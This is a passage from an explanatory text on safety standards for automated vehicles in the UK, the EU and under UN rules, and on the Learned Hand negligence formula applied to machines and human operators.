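Before a vehicle goes on sale, its competence is easier to test than its crash rate. Britain's draft safety principles, published in June 2026, cover behaviour such as obeying traffic laws, controlling the vehicle and responding to hazards. They set no numerical target for crashes, partly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they have met one. Koopman and Widen give a British rate of one death per 192 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 576 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that it was safer. But a driving test can easily miss a rare failure shared across the fleet,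 so the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires the government to monitor the vehicles' performance each year.

The draft also says that vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, and that any comparison with people should use unimpaired, undistracted drivers in similar places. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard than careful and competent driving, while others feared that a higher standard would delay the benefits of automated vehicles. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

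The EU's rules combine the two kinds of standard. The original 2022 text, on EUR-Lex, requires vehicles to be free of "unreasonable safety risks" compared with similar transport services. Manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, considering accident data and the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles. The rules also forbid ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside it.

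The EU has also limited exposure by allowing no more than 1,500 registrations a year of each vehicle type under its small-series scheme. This caps the total harm from a new system while evidence builds up. But according to official reasoning reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, technical and regulatory progress since 2022 has made large-scale deployment possible. The Commission amended the 2022 rules in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

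In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk. Session reports published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* explain that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, monitoring and a *safety case*, the manufacturer's structured argument that its system is safe. Proposed wording in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers explain their definition of a competent and careful driver, without favouring any one method, so two companies could meet the same standard with different human benchmarks.

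The forum had two texts to vote on, a global technical regulation and a UN regulation. This may explain why UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, while the UK government expected early 2027.

### Negligence and the cost of precautions

After an accident, a court may have to decide whether someone should have taken more care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for skipping a precaution if

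B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss, so P × L is the expected loss without the precaution. If the precaution makes the accident less likely but doesn't rule it out, its cost should be compared with the reduction in expected loss. By this test, Knight Capital would have been negligent to skip the second technician's check in the earlier example if the check cost less than $41,400 per deployment.

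An operator can have a lower expected loss than a human and still fail this test. Suppose the invoice company's machine loses $5 an invoice and a human loses $10. If confirming suppliers' bank details would cost 50 cents an invoice and save $2, the company is negligent if it doesn't confirm them. The formula compares the machine with and without the precaution, so the human's higher loss doesn't excuse the company.

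The formula can also weigh against using people for a job. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios that could have warned of a storm, even though most of the industry didn't provide them. By the same reasoning, a firm might one day be negligent for leaving a dangerous job to a person when a much safer machine was available at little extra cost.

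Courts rarely have reliable figures for P and L, so they usually ask more loosely what a reasonable person would have done. The formula also weighs a dollar the company saves the same as a dollar a victim loses. British workplace safety law favours the victim, since employers must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the benefit, the company would have to spend up to $6 to prevent $2 of expected loss.

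Some American legal rules do not depend on expected loss. Koopman and Widen explain that a driver who breaks a traffic law without an excuse is automatically negligent, however safe their record. Courts have not settled how this rule applies to a computer driver. If they treat it like a human driver, a manufacturer could be liable when one of its cars runs a red light and kills someone, even if the fleet had halved road deaths.
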